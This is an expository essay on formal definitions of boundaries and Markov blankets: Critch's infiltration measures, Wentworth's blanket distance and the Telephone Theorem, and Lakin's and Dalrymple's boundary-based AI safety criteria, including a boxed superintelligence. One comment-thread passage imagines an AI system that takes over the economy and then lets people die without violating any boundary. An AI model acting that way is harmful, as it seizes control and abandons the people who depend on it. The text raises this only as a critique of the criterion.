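In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) builds into his definition a test of how much information gets past the blanket, which the soup and flock examples lacked. He wanted an account of boundaries that covers cell membranes, garden fences and national borders, and he assumed that all of them leak. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) goes further and claims that the only true physical blanket is the light cone, the limit that the speed of light sets on what can affect what.

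### The four parts of the definition

Critch defines a living system rather than an agent, because living systems are often not very agent-like. A living system is (a) a part of the world with (b) a boundary that approximately separates its interior, the "viscera", from everything else. The boundary has (c) an active part that carries influence outward and a passive part that carries influence inward. The boundary and viscera together (d) carry out a decision-making process that keeps all four properties true.

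For part (a), Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states $W_0, W_1, \ldots$ in which the future depends on the past only through the present. Each $W_t$ is a complete description of the world at that moment, not someone's simplified model of it. A starting distribution and a rule for moving from one state to the next determine a probability distribution $\phi$ over histories. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics but doesn't think this makes the concept useless. The thermostat world is a chain of this kind with 32 possible states.

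For parts (b) and (c), the state must split into four factors: viscera $V$, active boundary $A$, passive boundary $P$ and environment $E$. The split must be one-to-one, so that the factors leave nothing out and count nothing twice, but the factors need not be separate regions of space. The thermostat divides as it did in Friston's scheme, with C as $V$, H as $A$, S as $P$, and O and R together as $E$.

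With four factors, there are sixteen possible arrows from one step to the next. Critch wants four of them to be nearly absent, those from $E$ to $V$, from $E$ to $A$, from $V$ to $P$ and from $V$ to $E$. Friston's equations omit the same four influences, but Critch does not add a same-time condition.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch measures the unwanted influence with conditional mutual information:

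$$\mathrm{Infil}(\phi) = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I_\phi\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big),$$
$$\mathrm{Exfil}(\phi) = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I_\phi\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big).$$

"Agg" stands for any way of combining the values over time, such as an average or a maximum. Suppose someone knows the current state of the whole interior and the whole boundary. Infiltration is the number of extra bits that the environment's current state would give them about the next state of the interior and the active boundary. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. If both are zero, all inward influence passes through $P$ and all outward influence passes through $A$. Critch calls the general case, where both are small, an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

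In the frozen room, the memory's next state is a copy of S and the heater's next state is a copy of C. S, C and H therefore determine both exactly, so infiltration is zero. Exfiltration is also zero, since neither the room nor the sensor depends on the memory. The same-time blanket still fails by 0.12 bits, but infiltration is zero despite this because it measures only the influence that arrives in a single step.

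### A thermostat with a fault

The thermostat in the fresh room now has a wiring fault. At each step, its memory copies the room directly with probability 0.1 and copies the sensor reading otherwise.

Someone who knows the reading will predict that the memory is about to match it. The room has just taken a new random value, so it differs from the reading half the time, and the prediction fails with probability $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The uncertainty about the memory is then $h(0.05)$, where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.

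Next, tell this person the state of the room as well. If it agrees with the reading, the memory's next state is certain. If it disagrees, the memory follows the room with probability 0.1, which leaves an uncertainty of $h(0.1)$. The two cases are equally likely, so

$$\mathrm{Infil} = h(0.05) - \tfrac{1}{2}h(0.1) \approx 0.2864 - 0.2345 \approx 0.052 \text{ bits per step}.$$

In the frozen room, the same fault gives an infiltration of only about 0.007 bits per step, because S, C and H together already reveal most of the information about the room. The fault also helps the thermostat slightly, since the memory is now right 91 percent of the time instead of 90. So infiltration depends on the surroundings as well as the wiring, and a positive value doesn't mean anything has gone wrong.

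A low value doesn't rule out a fatal leak either. Suppose that lightning has a one-in-a-thousand chance of striking at each step, that a strike destroys the controller, and that nothing else leaks. Whether lightning strikes carries at most $h(0.001)$, or about 0.011 bits, so the measured leak is much smaller than the one from the harmless fault in the fresh room. Taking the maximum over time instead of the average doesn't solve this, because mutual information is already an average over possible histories.

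### Decision rules and survival

Critch uses the same factors to define a decision. A decision rule $r$ takes the current $V$, $A$ and $P$, but not $E$, and gives probabilities for the next $V$ and $A$. The corresponding rule for the outside, which he calls a situation rule, takes $A$, $P$ and $E$ and gives probabilities for the next $P$ and $E$.

The true probabilities of the next $V$ and $A$ may depend on $E$, so a decision rule can be wrong about them. Critch allows various measures of this error, as long as they are zero exactly when the rule gives the true probabilities in every state. If the error is zero, the true probabilities don't depend on $E$ once $V$, $A$ and $P$ are known, which is what zero infiltration means.

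One of his suggested measures is the average KL divergence of the true probabilities from the rule's. With primes for the next step, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{error of } r = I\big((V',A');E \mid V,A,P\big) + \text{average of } D\big(p(v',a' \mid v,a,p)\,\|\,r(v',a' \mid v,a,p)\big).$$

The best rule makes the second part zero, so one step's infiltration is the smallest error that any decision rule can achieve. For the faulty thermostat in the fresh room, the best rule stores the reading but gets it wrong one time in twenty, and its error is 0.052 bits. A rule that gives mistakes a probability of one in ten has a further 0.024 bits of error. A rule that gives mistakes zero probability has infinite error, because mistakes do happen. That rule has only a small error under Critch's other suggestion, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to be moved to turn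 one distribution into the other.

For part (d), Critch adds up the error over a period of time. If one rule keeps fitting, the boundary must have stayed mostly intact, and the system's own choices can't have done much to stop the rule from applying. He treats this as the system surviving as a decision-maker. Similarly, a situation rule that keeps fitting describes an environment that remains hospitable, which he connects to the idea of a niche.

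This is a weak test of whether the system keeps itself going. Critch stresses that the error measures how well a rule predicts the system, not how well the system decides. A stone can pass because a simple rule predicts what it does, and so can the thermostat in the frozen room, whose heater has no effect on anything. To find out whether a system's choices keep it in existence, we would have to compare what happens with what would happen if it chose differently. A good fit to its actual behaviour doesn't provide that comparison.

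### Who chooses the factors

Infiltration and exfiltration measure leaks in a division of the world that somebody has already chosen. In the full thermostat world with the same wiring fault, infiltration falls to zero if we count the room as part of the passive boundary instead of the environment, because the direct copy now comes from something we have classed as part of what the thermostat perceives. Both measures are also zero if we put the whole world in the environment, or all of it in the viscera. Minimising leaks therefore can't find an agent unless we also restrict which divisions are allowed.

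Like ordinary blankets, the measures do not distinguish the agent from its environment. Swapping $V$ with $E$ and $A$ with $P$ turns infiltration into exfiltration. In a comment on Critch's post, Scott Garrabrant welcomed the attention to the direction of influence but argued that the theory does not yet need to treat agent and environment differently.

Garrabrant also doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. He would define one part as the smallest containing all the information flowing out of the viscera, and the other as the smallest containing all the information flowing in from the environment, so the two could overlap. Critch replied that one could use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate how much each side controls each feature, and assign the feature accordingly. Garrabrant answered that some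 features would still seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. The skin of two hands in a handshake might be an example.

The division also stays the same over time, whereas organisms change. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) objects to stable blankets in general, arguing that living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. Critch can partly answer this because his factors are functions of the whole state of the world, so $P$ could describe whichever molecules currently make up the membrane. A similar approach might help with agents that change position. Another commenter on his post raised the harder cases of a baby, which gradually acquires its boundaries, and a dying person, who gradually loses them. A fixed division has to assign an interior to the baby even before conception.

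### Crossing a boundary without violating it

Organisms sometimes open their boundaries on purpose. Critch counts a crossing as a violation only if it goes against the other system's decision rule. In his example, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads it to open up. If Alex does so in a way that leaves Bailey's rule working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

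He describes this test in words but gives no formula. Infiltration can't replace it. Bailey's next interior state depends on DNA that was in its environment, so unless we count that DNA as part of Bailey's passive boundary, infiltration is positive, just as it would be if Alex had forced the DNA in. To tell the two cases apart, we have to know what Bailey's rule would have produced.

Critch also speculates that colonies of quite different living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries, and he thinks there is a theorem to be found. His reason is that boundaries could be a "Schelling" concept, one that different parties would settle on because it stands out to all of them. He argues that mutual information and causation mean the same to everyone, while preferences are often peculiar to one party. He also points to the Belmont Report, an American statement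 of ethical principles for research on human subjects, which requires scientists to respect people's autonomy.

But parties that share the formulas may still disagree about the boundary, because they also need to agree on the four factors and on the distribution over histories. Depending on these, the faulty thermostat's infiltration can be 0.052, 0.007 or zero. Agreement is easier to imagine for a cell membrane than for the boundary around a person's thinking, which is closer to what the Belmont Report protects. The report is also an agreement among humans about humans, so it provides little evidence about what very different kinds of systems would agree to.

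### Where Critch departs from Friston

Critch found the similarity to Friston's picture encouraging, but built his own version on Pearl's causal networks because he could not tell what Friston counted as a decision, an inference or an action. He makes three objections to a 2022 book by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, which treats living systems as minimising free energy. First, many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of optimising. Second, he thinks the assumption of energy minimisation overlooks that organisms can bargain collectively to save energy and use it for other goals. Third, he thinks organisms exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise.

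The second objection seems to be based on a confusion between two kinds of energy. Friston's free energy is a statistical quantity, which an organism can't store. The other two objections describe a real difference. Critch's decision rule can describe an optimiser, a satisficer or something that is neither, so his definition doesn't depend on the disputed claim that internal states encode correct beliefs. But because the rule is so flexible, the stone also meets his definition.

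### Boundaries as a safety criterion for AI

Chris Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, turns the measure into a safety criterion: "Boundary violations are infiltration across human Markov blankets." This is broader than Critch's notion because it counts every inward crossing as a violation. Lakin accepts that real people leak, since viruses get in and brain waves get out, but argues that people actively try to reduce this. He suggests that an AI system could find the blankets through causal discovery, working out from data which variables influence which others.

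Defining safety in terms of boundaries is attractive because an AI system wouldn't need to know what anyone wants. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin gives the example of a bacterium, which one can respect by leaving its membrane intact. He presents this as a minimum standard of safety, not a complete account of how AI should behave.

Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) describes a possible use of the idea in the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal by David Dalrymple (davidad). Under this proposal, people keep a superintelligent system in a box and extract only plans that verifiably meet certain safety criteria. One criterion is that a plan must not violate the natural boundaries of humans. This could cover violence and pandemics, but probably not cancer, because a tumour grows inside the blanket.

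A commenter on Lakin's safety post asked what counts as "piercing" a boundary. Dalrymple answered that an action pierces it if the action makes a model with the boundary in it predict worse, compared with the best model that has the same factors but allows any influence to cross. This is close to Critch's description error. He then judged the commenter's cases:

| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
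|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech arrives through the senses |
| Destroying all their food sources | Almost surely not | Safety needs separate goals for food and water |
| Withholding a cure | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact |
| Encasing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
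| Giving them food they would have bought | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade they will accept because of an ad they saw | Definitely not | The person offering it did not corrupt their tendencies |
| Showing them the ad | Maybe | It depends on whether the ad's influence is of a normal kind |

Dalrymple calls the last case a weak point and thinks psychological harm needs further criteria. The difficulty arises because the formula for infiltration counts only what bypasses the passive boundary, so it leaves out a lie that someone reads. Likewise, holding a match to the thermostat's sensor can leave the room cold with no infiltration. A commenter on Lakin's earlier post observed that it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can reach you only through the expected channels. Another commenter, on Lakin's later post, asked how a virus differs from a nutrient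 when a cell lets both in, and could see no way to separate them without referring to what the cell prefers, which the approach was meant to avoid.

Some harms don't involve the victim's boundary. One critic imagines someone who wants to hurt a man called Steve and so secretly creates and torments minds that Steve would care about. Nothing inside Steve's boundary changes. We could extend the boundary to cover such cases, but another commenter argued that a boundary wide enough to guarantee safety would overlap with everyone else's. People would then have to cross it constantly, and implied consent, rather than the boundary, would determine which crossings are acceptable.

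In the comments on the compilation, another critic argued that it can be right to cross a boundary, for example by cutting into a patient during surgery or killing Hitler in 1940. The critic also argued that respecting boundaries can be wrong. An AI system that has taken over the whole economy could wait until people can no longer look after themselves, then stop maintaining the economy and let them die without crossing anyone's boundary. Lakin replied that the patient has consented, and that the AI system would be guilty of a kind of theft if it had promised its support. Both replies rely on agreements, which infiltration doesn't measure. In the Hitler case, Lakin wondered whether the theory should minimise the total number of violations, but he disliked how close that comes to utilitarianism and left the question open.

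## Distance as the number of nested blankets

Critch's measures concern one boundary at a time. Most worlds contain many nested blankets, and Wentworth uses a series of them to define distance. Each blanket in the series must cut off all the earlier ones from the rest of the graph. Two parts of the world are far apart when many such blankets lie between them.

Wentworth's main example is a toaster and a device that estimates its temperature from air some distance away. Each layer of air around the toaster is a blanket, because heat reaches the next layer only by passing through it. Blankets can also separate events in time. For a box of gas, each blanket is a snapshot of every molecule at one moment, since the gas's past affects its future only through its present state. Similarly, snapshots of the world lie between planning a party and holding it. The party example matters to Wentworth because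 he thinks of agents as systems that steer distant things.

Wentworth represents a blanket by a line that cuts through arrows. Each arrow carries the value of the variable at its tail, and the blanket consists of the values carried across the line. To get the blanket of a single variable, we draw the line around the variable and its children. The arrows that cross it carry the values of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents, which make up the usual Markov blanket.

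### Counting the blankets

Wentworth is interested in the limit of very many layers. For a finite network, we can use standard graph theory to turn his definition into a number, though this argument is not his.

First, join every two parents that share a child, and then drop the arrowheads. In the resulting graph, a set of variables is a structural blanket between $x$ and $y$ if it contains neither of them and every path from one to the other passes through it. Let $d$ be the number of links in the shortest path. Then

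$$\text{largest number of non-overlapping blankets between } x \text{ and } y = d - 1,$$

which is also the number of variables inside the shortest path.

There can't be more than $d-1$ non-overlapping blankets. Each one has to block the shortest path, so it must contain at least one of the $d-1$ variables between the path's endpoints, and no two can contain the same one.

To construct $d-1$ nested blankets, let $L_k$ be the set of variables exactly $k$ links from $x$. A path from $x$ to $y$ starts at distance 0 and ends at distance $d$. Each link changes the distance by at most one, so the path must pass through every layer from $L_1$ to $L_{d-1}$. Each of these layers is therefore a blanket. They don't overlap, and each one separates all the earlier ones from $y$, as Wentworth requires.

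The blankets must not overlap. If they could, we could get from one column of a square grid to the next by replacing one variable at a time, and every intermediate set would also be a blanket. The count would then depend on the grid's width as well as its length.

No link in the full thermostat's graph spans more than one step, so the shortest path from the memory at step 0 to the memory at step 9 has nine links, and there are eight blankets between them. The snapshots of the whole world at steps 1 to 8 are one series of eight blankets, and the layers $L_1$ to $L_8$ are another. $L_1$ contains the sensor at step 0 and the memory and heater at step 1, so it isn't a snapshot of any moment. The graph determines the number of blankets, but it doesn't determine which series to use.

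The number of links $d$ is a distance in the ordinary sense. It is the same in both directions, and a detour never makes it shorter. If no path exists, the two variables are independent and infinitely far apart.

### What the count depends on

The count depends on how finely the model divides the world. A sensor reading and the memory that stores it are neighbours in the thermostat's graph, with no blanket between them. If we model the wire that joins them as ten segments, each passing the reading to the next, there are ten blankets between them. Merging the segments into one variable leaves a single blanket. Dividing time more finely also raises the count. If we recorded the thermostat twice as often, the eight blankets between the first and last states of the memory would become seventeen, although the thermostat itself would not have changed.

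So a count means little unless something fixes the variables. Comparisons within one model are more reliable. If one device is ten layers of air from the toaster and another is a thousand, halving the thickness of every layer roughly doubles both counts and barely changes their ratio. But the ratio can change if we refine only one part of the model.

Independent variables can also be neighbours. At step 0 the weather and the heater are independent, but both affect the room at step 1, so the graph joins them. No blanket fits between them, because a blanket divides the whole world and the room at step 1 must be inside the blanket, outside it or part of it. If the room is part of the blanket, it is a known collider, which makes the weather and the heater dependent. If it is inside or outside, it depends directly on a variable on the other side.

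A weak link shortens this distance as much as a strong one. In the frozen room, two blankets separate the room at step 4 from the memory at step 5, since the shortest path runs through the room at step 3 and the sensor at step 4. The wiring fault that sometimes copies the room straight into the memory adds an arrow between them, which leaves no blankets even though the fault leaks only 0.007 bits per step.

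### A star seen in one glance

One commenter objected that information can cover a great distance in a single hop, as when someone sees a star. If somebody photographed a star ten light years away a century ago, and we look at the picture now, the information has travelled for 110 years in only two hops.

Wentworth replied that the light does pass through many layers. It crosses light years of mostly empty space, where it could weaken or hit something, and the photograph has to survive every year in between. It feels like one hop because almost nothing is lost at each step.

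This works if the model has variables for the light at every stage of its journey. A coarser model with one arrow from star to eye would still make them neighbours, so the reply relies on physics for the finer variables. Physical influences pass through the places in between, which gives some reason to prefer the finer model, but physics doesn't determine how thick each layer should be.

The reply also separates distance from information loss. Suppose a fair bit passes through ten copying steps, each of which flips it with probability 0.1. The final copy carries about 0.008 bits of information about the original. If the bit instead passes through a million steps that each flip it with probability one in a billion, the final copy carries about 0.99 bits. It is much farther from the original by the count, yet it still carries almost all the information about it. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem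 addresses the separate question of what information survives over many layers.

### How thick a blanket has to be

*Robustness of quantum Markov chains* shows that for ordinary random variables, a blanket's leak, measured by conditional mutual information, equals the smallest KL divergence of the true distribution from any distribution in which the blanket screens perfectly.

Statistical physicists study how this leak shrinks as the separating region gets thicker. Sang and Hsieh (2024), in *Stability of mixed-state quantum phases via finite Markov length*, surround a region $A$ with a buffer $B$ and call everything beyond it $C$. The leak is then $I(A;C \mid B)$. They say that a system has Markov length $\xi$ if

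$$I(A;C \mid B) \le \mathrm{poly}(|A|,|C|)\; e^{-\mathrm{dist}(A,C)/\xi},$$

where the first factor is a polynomial in the sizes of the two regions. Thickening the buffer by $\xi$ cuts the exponential factor to about 37 percent of its previous value.

Sang and Hsieh work with quantum states. If noise damages $A$ and little leaks past $B$, an operation on $A$ and $B$ alone can approximately repair the damage, with an error that depends on the size of the leak.

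In some systems, strength increases with the number of blankets. For systems in equilibrium at high temperature, *High-temperature Gibbs states are uniformly Markovian and trivial* (2026) bounds the leak by a sum of terms that each fall exponentially with the shortest-path distance between a point on the edge of $A$ and a point on the edge of $C$. Each additional layer then lowers the bound by a constant factor.

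If variables in a classical system interact directly only over a short range and the system is in thermal equilibrium, the leak is exactly zero once the buffer is thicker than that range. Lloyd, Abanin and Gopalakrishnan (2025), in *Diverging conditional correlation lengths in the approach to high temperature*, derive this from the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which links conditional independence to local interactions. The Markov length is then zero even if distant parts of the system are strongly correlated, because it measures how thick a blanket must be rather than how far an influence reaches.

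Lloyd and colleagues also analyse a non-equilibrium system that closely resembles the frozen room. A row of spins, each pointing up or down, starts out all up or all down with equal probability. Noise then flips some of the spins, each independently of the others, so every spin is a noisy reading of one hidden bit, the shared starting direction. If we leave that bit out of the graph, every reading depends directly on every other, so there are no blankets between two readings, however many spins lie between them.

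The leak still falls quickly. If each reading is wrong one time in ten, two readings share 0.32 bits. This drops to 0.091 bits given one other reading, 0.061 given two, and 0.025 given three. In the long run, each additional reading multiplies the leak by about 0.6, which corresponds to a Markov length of about two readings. The leak falls because a majority vote among the readings in the buffer soon reveals the hidden bit, so the reading on the far side adds little.

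With more noise, the vote needs more readings. If each reading is wrong 45 percent of the time, Lloyd and colleagues' formula for heavy noise gives a Markov length of 200 readings. But there is hardly any dependence left to screen off, because two readings share less than 0.0001 bits of information even when none of the others are known. As the readings approach pure noise, the Markov length grows without limit while the leak goes to zero, so a long Markov length can accompany a very small dependence.

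An infinite Markov length can be even less significant, because any leak that falls more slowly than exponentially gives one, however small the leak becomes. Chen and Grover (2026), in *Markov length can diverge in systems whose universal physics is spatially Markovian*, start from an equilibrium system that screens perfectly and add a small disturbance that keeps it out of equilibrium. In their formula for one two-dimensional model, the leak falls as the inverse sixth power of the buffer's thickness, so doubling the thickness cuts it by a factor of 64. The Markov length is still infinite, yet the leak disappears if the grid of variables is made ever finer while the regions keep their size. For quantum states, Newsom and Levin (2026), in *An Instability of the Quantum Markov Length*, show that even weak local noise can turn a finite length into an infinite one. Reporting how the leak depends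 on thickness is safer than reducing it to a single length.

The same measure works across time. *Universal Scaling of Conditional Mutual Information in Classical Stochastic Dynamics* (Wang, Liang and Yang, 2026) studies a model in which particles hop at random along an infinite line, and someone records at every step whether one particular site is occupied. The first and last records remain dependent given all the records in between, because the rest of the line carries information about the past that the records leave out. This dependence falls only as the inverse square of the time between them. A snapshot of the whole line would screen the past from the future perfectly. Wentworth's snapshots of a gas likewise work as blankets only because they include every molecule. A coarser record, such as the temperature at one point, would generally leave the past and future dependent.

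### Markov blanket density

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, assigns a strength to every point in space. Around each point $x$ he draws two spheres. The variables within the smaller one are internal ($\mu$), those between the two are the blanket ($b$), and everything farther out is external ($\eta$). The density at $x$ is

$$\rho(x) = 1 - \frac{I(\mu;\eta \mid b)}{I(\mu;\eta)}.$$

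The density is 1 if the blanket accounts for all the dependence between inside and outside, and 0 if the leak is as large as the dependence without conditioning on the blanket. In the frozen room, with the memory as internal, the current sensor and heater as the blanket, and the room as external, the leak is 0.12 bits out of 0.53, so the density is 0.77.

The definition assumes that the probabilities vary smoothly from place to place and never reach zero, so a sharp edge such as a cell membrane can only be approximated. It also requires choosing the two radii, which are 0.1 and 0.2 in Possati's simulations. This choice fixes the thickness of the blanket, so the density, unlike the Markov length, can't show whether a slightly thicker blanket would stop the leak. The procedure draws spheres around every point, so it maps how well such spheres screen but doesn't identify any of them as an agent.

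The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because conditioning can increase the information two variables carry about each other, as it does for two coins once we learn whether they match. Possati adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and replaces any value outside the range with one just inside it. In the fresh room, where the memory carries no information about the room's present state, these adjustments give a density close to 1. A region that is independent of its surroundings therefore scores as highly as one with an excellent blanket.

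Possati takes a high density to mean that inside and outside are barely coupled, but this doesn't follow from the definition of density. In his model, an agent moves to reduce free energy, at a speed proportional to $1-\rho$, and stops where the density is 1 because no inference is possible there. In the three-variable example of Da Costa and colleagues, the blanket is perfect and the density is 1, yet inside and outside share 0.085 bits and the average internal state determines the average external one. All the shared information passes through the blanket, so the inside can reflect the outside even where Possati's agent would stop.

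## The Telephone Theorem: what survives over a long distance

The number of blankets between two parts of the world doesn't tell us how much we can learn about one from the other. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth asks what kind of information can survive as the number of blankets grows without limit. The name comes from the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The wording is usually garbled by the end, but the last player may still know roughly how long the message was.

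According to Wentworth, information lasts only if some quantity stays the same from each layer to the next, or gets ever closer to doing so. He calls this a deterministic constraint. He hopes it explains why a few numbers, such as a temperature, are often all that matters about something far away.

### Why the information settles down

Let $M_0$ be the source, and let $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ be blankets nested around it. Once we know $M_n$, nothing inside it tells us any more about $M_{n+1}$, so the layers form a chain:

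$$M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \cdots$$

By the data processing inequality, $I(M_0;M_{n+1}) \le I(M_0;M_n)$. The information about the source never rises, and it can't go below zero. If it is finite to begin with, it must therefore approach some limit. The amount that disappears at each step is

$$I(M_0;M_n) - I(M_0;M_{n+1}) = I(M_0;M_n \mid M_{n+1}),$$

which is what $M_n$ would still add for someone who already knows $M_{n+1}$. These losses can't add up to more than the information at the start. A one-bit source can lose 0.01 bits or more at no more than a hundred layers, for example, though the argument doesn't tell us which layers those are.

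### What a lossless step looks like

Leon Lang gives an exact statement for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. For any $n \ge 1$, the equality $I(M_0;M_n) = I(M_0;M_{n+1})$ holds exactly when there are functions $f_n$ and $f_{n+1}$ such that

1. $f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$ with probability 1, and
2. $P(M_0 \mid M_n = m) = P(M_0 \mid f_n(M_n) = f_n(m))$ for every possible value $m$, and likewise for $n+1$.

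The first condition is the deterministic constraint. The second makes $f_n(M_n)$ a summary of its layer that is as useful for predicting the source as the whole layer.

To prove this, first suppose that the step loses nothing. Then $M_0$ and $M_n$ are independent given $M_{n+1}$. Because of the chain, $M_0$ and $M_{n+1}$ are also independent given $M_n$. So if $m$ and $m'$ are values of the two layers that can occur together,

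$$P(M_0 \mid m) = P(M_0 \mid m, m') = P(M_0 \mid m').$$

Let $f_n(m)$ be the distribution $P(M_0 \mid M_n = m)$, the list of probabilities that an observer of $m$ should give to the possible values of the source. Define $f_{n+1}$ in the same way. The line above is then the first condition. The second holds because $f_n$ merges only values of the layer that give identical distributions over the source, and averaging identical distributions leaves them unchanged.

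Conversely, suppose two such functions exist. Let $m$ and $m'$ be values of $M_n$ and $M_{n+1}$ that can occur together, with shared summary $v$. By the second condition, $P(M_0 \mid m)$ is the distribution of the source given $f_n(M_n) = v$, and $P(M_0 \mid m')$ is its distribution given $f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) = v$. These two events coincide except with probability zero, so the distributions are equal. Because the variables form a chain, $P(M_0 \mid m, m')$ equals $P(M_0 \mid m)$, and so it also equals $P(M_0 \mid m')$. Therefore $M_0$ and $M_n$ are independent given $M_{n+1}$, and the loss is zero.

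The two functions can differ. The air around Wentworth's toaster gets cooler with distance, so the air temperature isn't constant from layer to layer. But we could still infer the same toaster temperature from each layer by correcting for its distance. Only unpredictable disturbances, such as small air currents, destroy information.

### Two bits passed down the line

Suppose that the source is a pair of independent fair bits. At each step, the first bit flips with probability 0.1 and the second never flips. After $n$ steps the first bit is wrong with probability $(1 - 0.8^n)/2$, and the information that remains about it is

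$$1 - h\!\left(\frac{1 - 0.8^n}{2}\right),$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a biased coin, as before. That gives 0.531 bits after one step, 0.079 after five and 0.008 after ten. The second bit keeps its full bit for ever. Together they carry 1.531 bits, then 1.079, then 1.008, and the total settles at exactly one bit. The value of the second bit is the deterministic constraint.

Any constant error rate, however small, would eventually wipe out the first bit. But if the error rate starts at 0.1 and halves at each step, about 0.33 bits survive forever, because the later steps lose so little, even though every step loses something. Wentworth's heading for the general lesson, "Information Not Perfectly Conserved Is Completely Lost", is therefore too strong if taken literally. Wentworth does allow for this case, since partial uncertainty can enter early on and only the later steps have to be nearly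 perfect.

### The string that doubles

Wentworth's example of a constraint that holds only in the limit uses string. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Layer $n$ has $2^n$ strings. Every cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, so no layer exactly determines the lengths in the next.

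Now consider the average length in each layer. Layer $k$ adds $2^k$ fresh errors, whose average has variance $\sigma^2/2^k$. The total variance of the average at layer $n$ is therefore

$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{2^n}\right) = \sigma^2\,(1 - 2^{-n}).$$

So layer $n$ is as good as a single measurement of the original string with an error of $\sigma\sqrt{1 - 2^{-n}}$. The plain average is the best estimate because all the strings in a layer are equally informative. The error never exceeds $\sigma$, however many layers we add. Between layers 9 and 10 the average typically moves by $\sigma/32$, and it moves less with each further layer.

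To put this in bits, suppose the original length is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. For comparison, the table includes a line of single strings, each cut to match the one before.

| Steps | Bit, error 0.1 | Bit, no error | Single string | Doubling strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 1 | 0.132 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.069 | 0.500 |
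| 100 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.500 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The doubling strings preserve half a bit because their redundancy grows, whereas a fixed amount of redundancy only delays the loss. Suppose each player in the noisy-bit game receives three slips of paper, each wrong with probability 0.1, and writes the majority verdict on three new slips. The error per step falls from 0.1 to 0.028, and 0.24 bits survive ten steps instead of 0.008. But the error per step is constant, so the surviving information still tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

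Growing redundancy doesn't always preserve information either. When each bit in a layer produces two noisy copies in the next, as in the strings, information about the first bit survives only if the error rate is below about 14.6 percent.

Wentworth suspects that every constraint that appears only in the limit involves an average over independent errors. The bit whose error rate halves with each player seems to be a counterexample, since it involves no averaging. But the example is artificial, because each player has to be twice as careful as the last. The conjecture may still hold for systems where the noise is the same at every step.

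### A box of gas

In the gas example, the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. The molecules collide chaotically, and the collisions quickly amplify quantum uncertainty until the details of an early snapshot are unrecoverable. According to Wentworth, only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box survive, because these are the same in every snapshot. Temperature, density and pressure are an equivalent set. This would explain why physicists can describe a gas with three numbers to predict it far ahead. If somebody found another conserved quantity, they would have to add it to the list.

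The theorem doesn't tell us which quantities are conserved, however. If a gas obeys Newton's laws exactly, each snapshot determines every earlier one, so no information is ever lost and the conserved "summary" is the whole initial state. (With infinitely precise positions, the information is also infinite, so the convergence argument doesn't apply.) To reduce that state to three numbers, we need noise and the physical claim that collisions scramble everything except the conserved quantities. That claim is plausible for a gas, but we would have to establish its counterpart separately for a cell or a thermostat.

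### From exact equality to convergence

Lang's finite version concerns a step that loses nothing. In most systems the losses only shrink, and Lang pointed out in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem* that the post gave no precise statement or proof for that case. He later supplied one with Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). Their theorem covers any chain of discrete or continuous variables. The distribution of the source given the layer, again written $f_n(M_n)$, converges in probability to some random variable $f_\infty$, which means that for any tolerance, the chance that $f_n(M_n)$ differs from $f_\infty$ by more than that tolerance goes to zero.

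The proof follows the same steps with approximate equalities. Far enough out, the loss between layer $n$ and any later layer $n+k$ is as small as we like. Because of the chain, that loss equals

$$I(M_0;M_n \mid M_{n+k}) = \text{average of } D\big(P(M_0 \mid M_n)\,\|\,P(M_0 \mid M_{n+k})\big).$$

A small KL divergence means that the two distributions are close. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, if only 0.01 bits of information about the source disappear between two layers, the probabilities of any statement about the source given each layer differ by at most six percentage points on average. The predictions based on all the later layers end up nearly the same, so they converge.

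I think this does close the gap, but "deterministic" now means less than it seemed to.

In the noisy-bit game, a player who receives the bit after ten steps should be 55.4 percent confident in it, and the next player should be 54.3 percent confident. Both figures approach 50 percent, but they differ at every step, so the exact constraint holds with probability zero at every layer. An appendix to the 2023 *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* notes that Wentworth knew the constraints were only approximate, but warns that readers of shorter summaries could easily conclude that only exactly conserved information survives, which the strings show is false.

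### How much the summary explains

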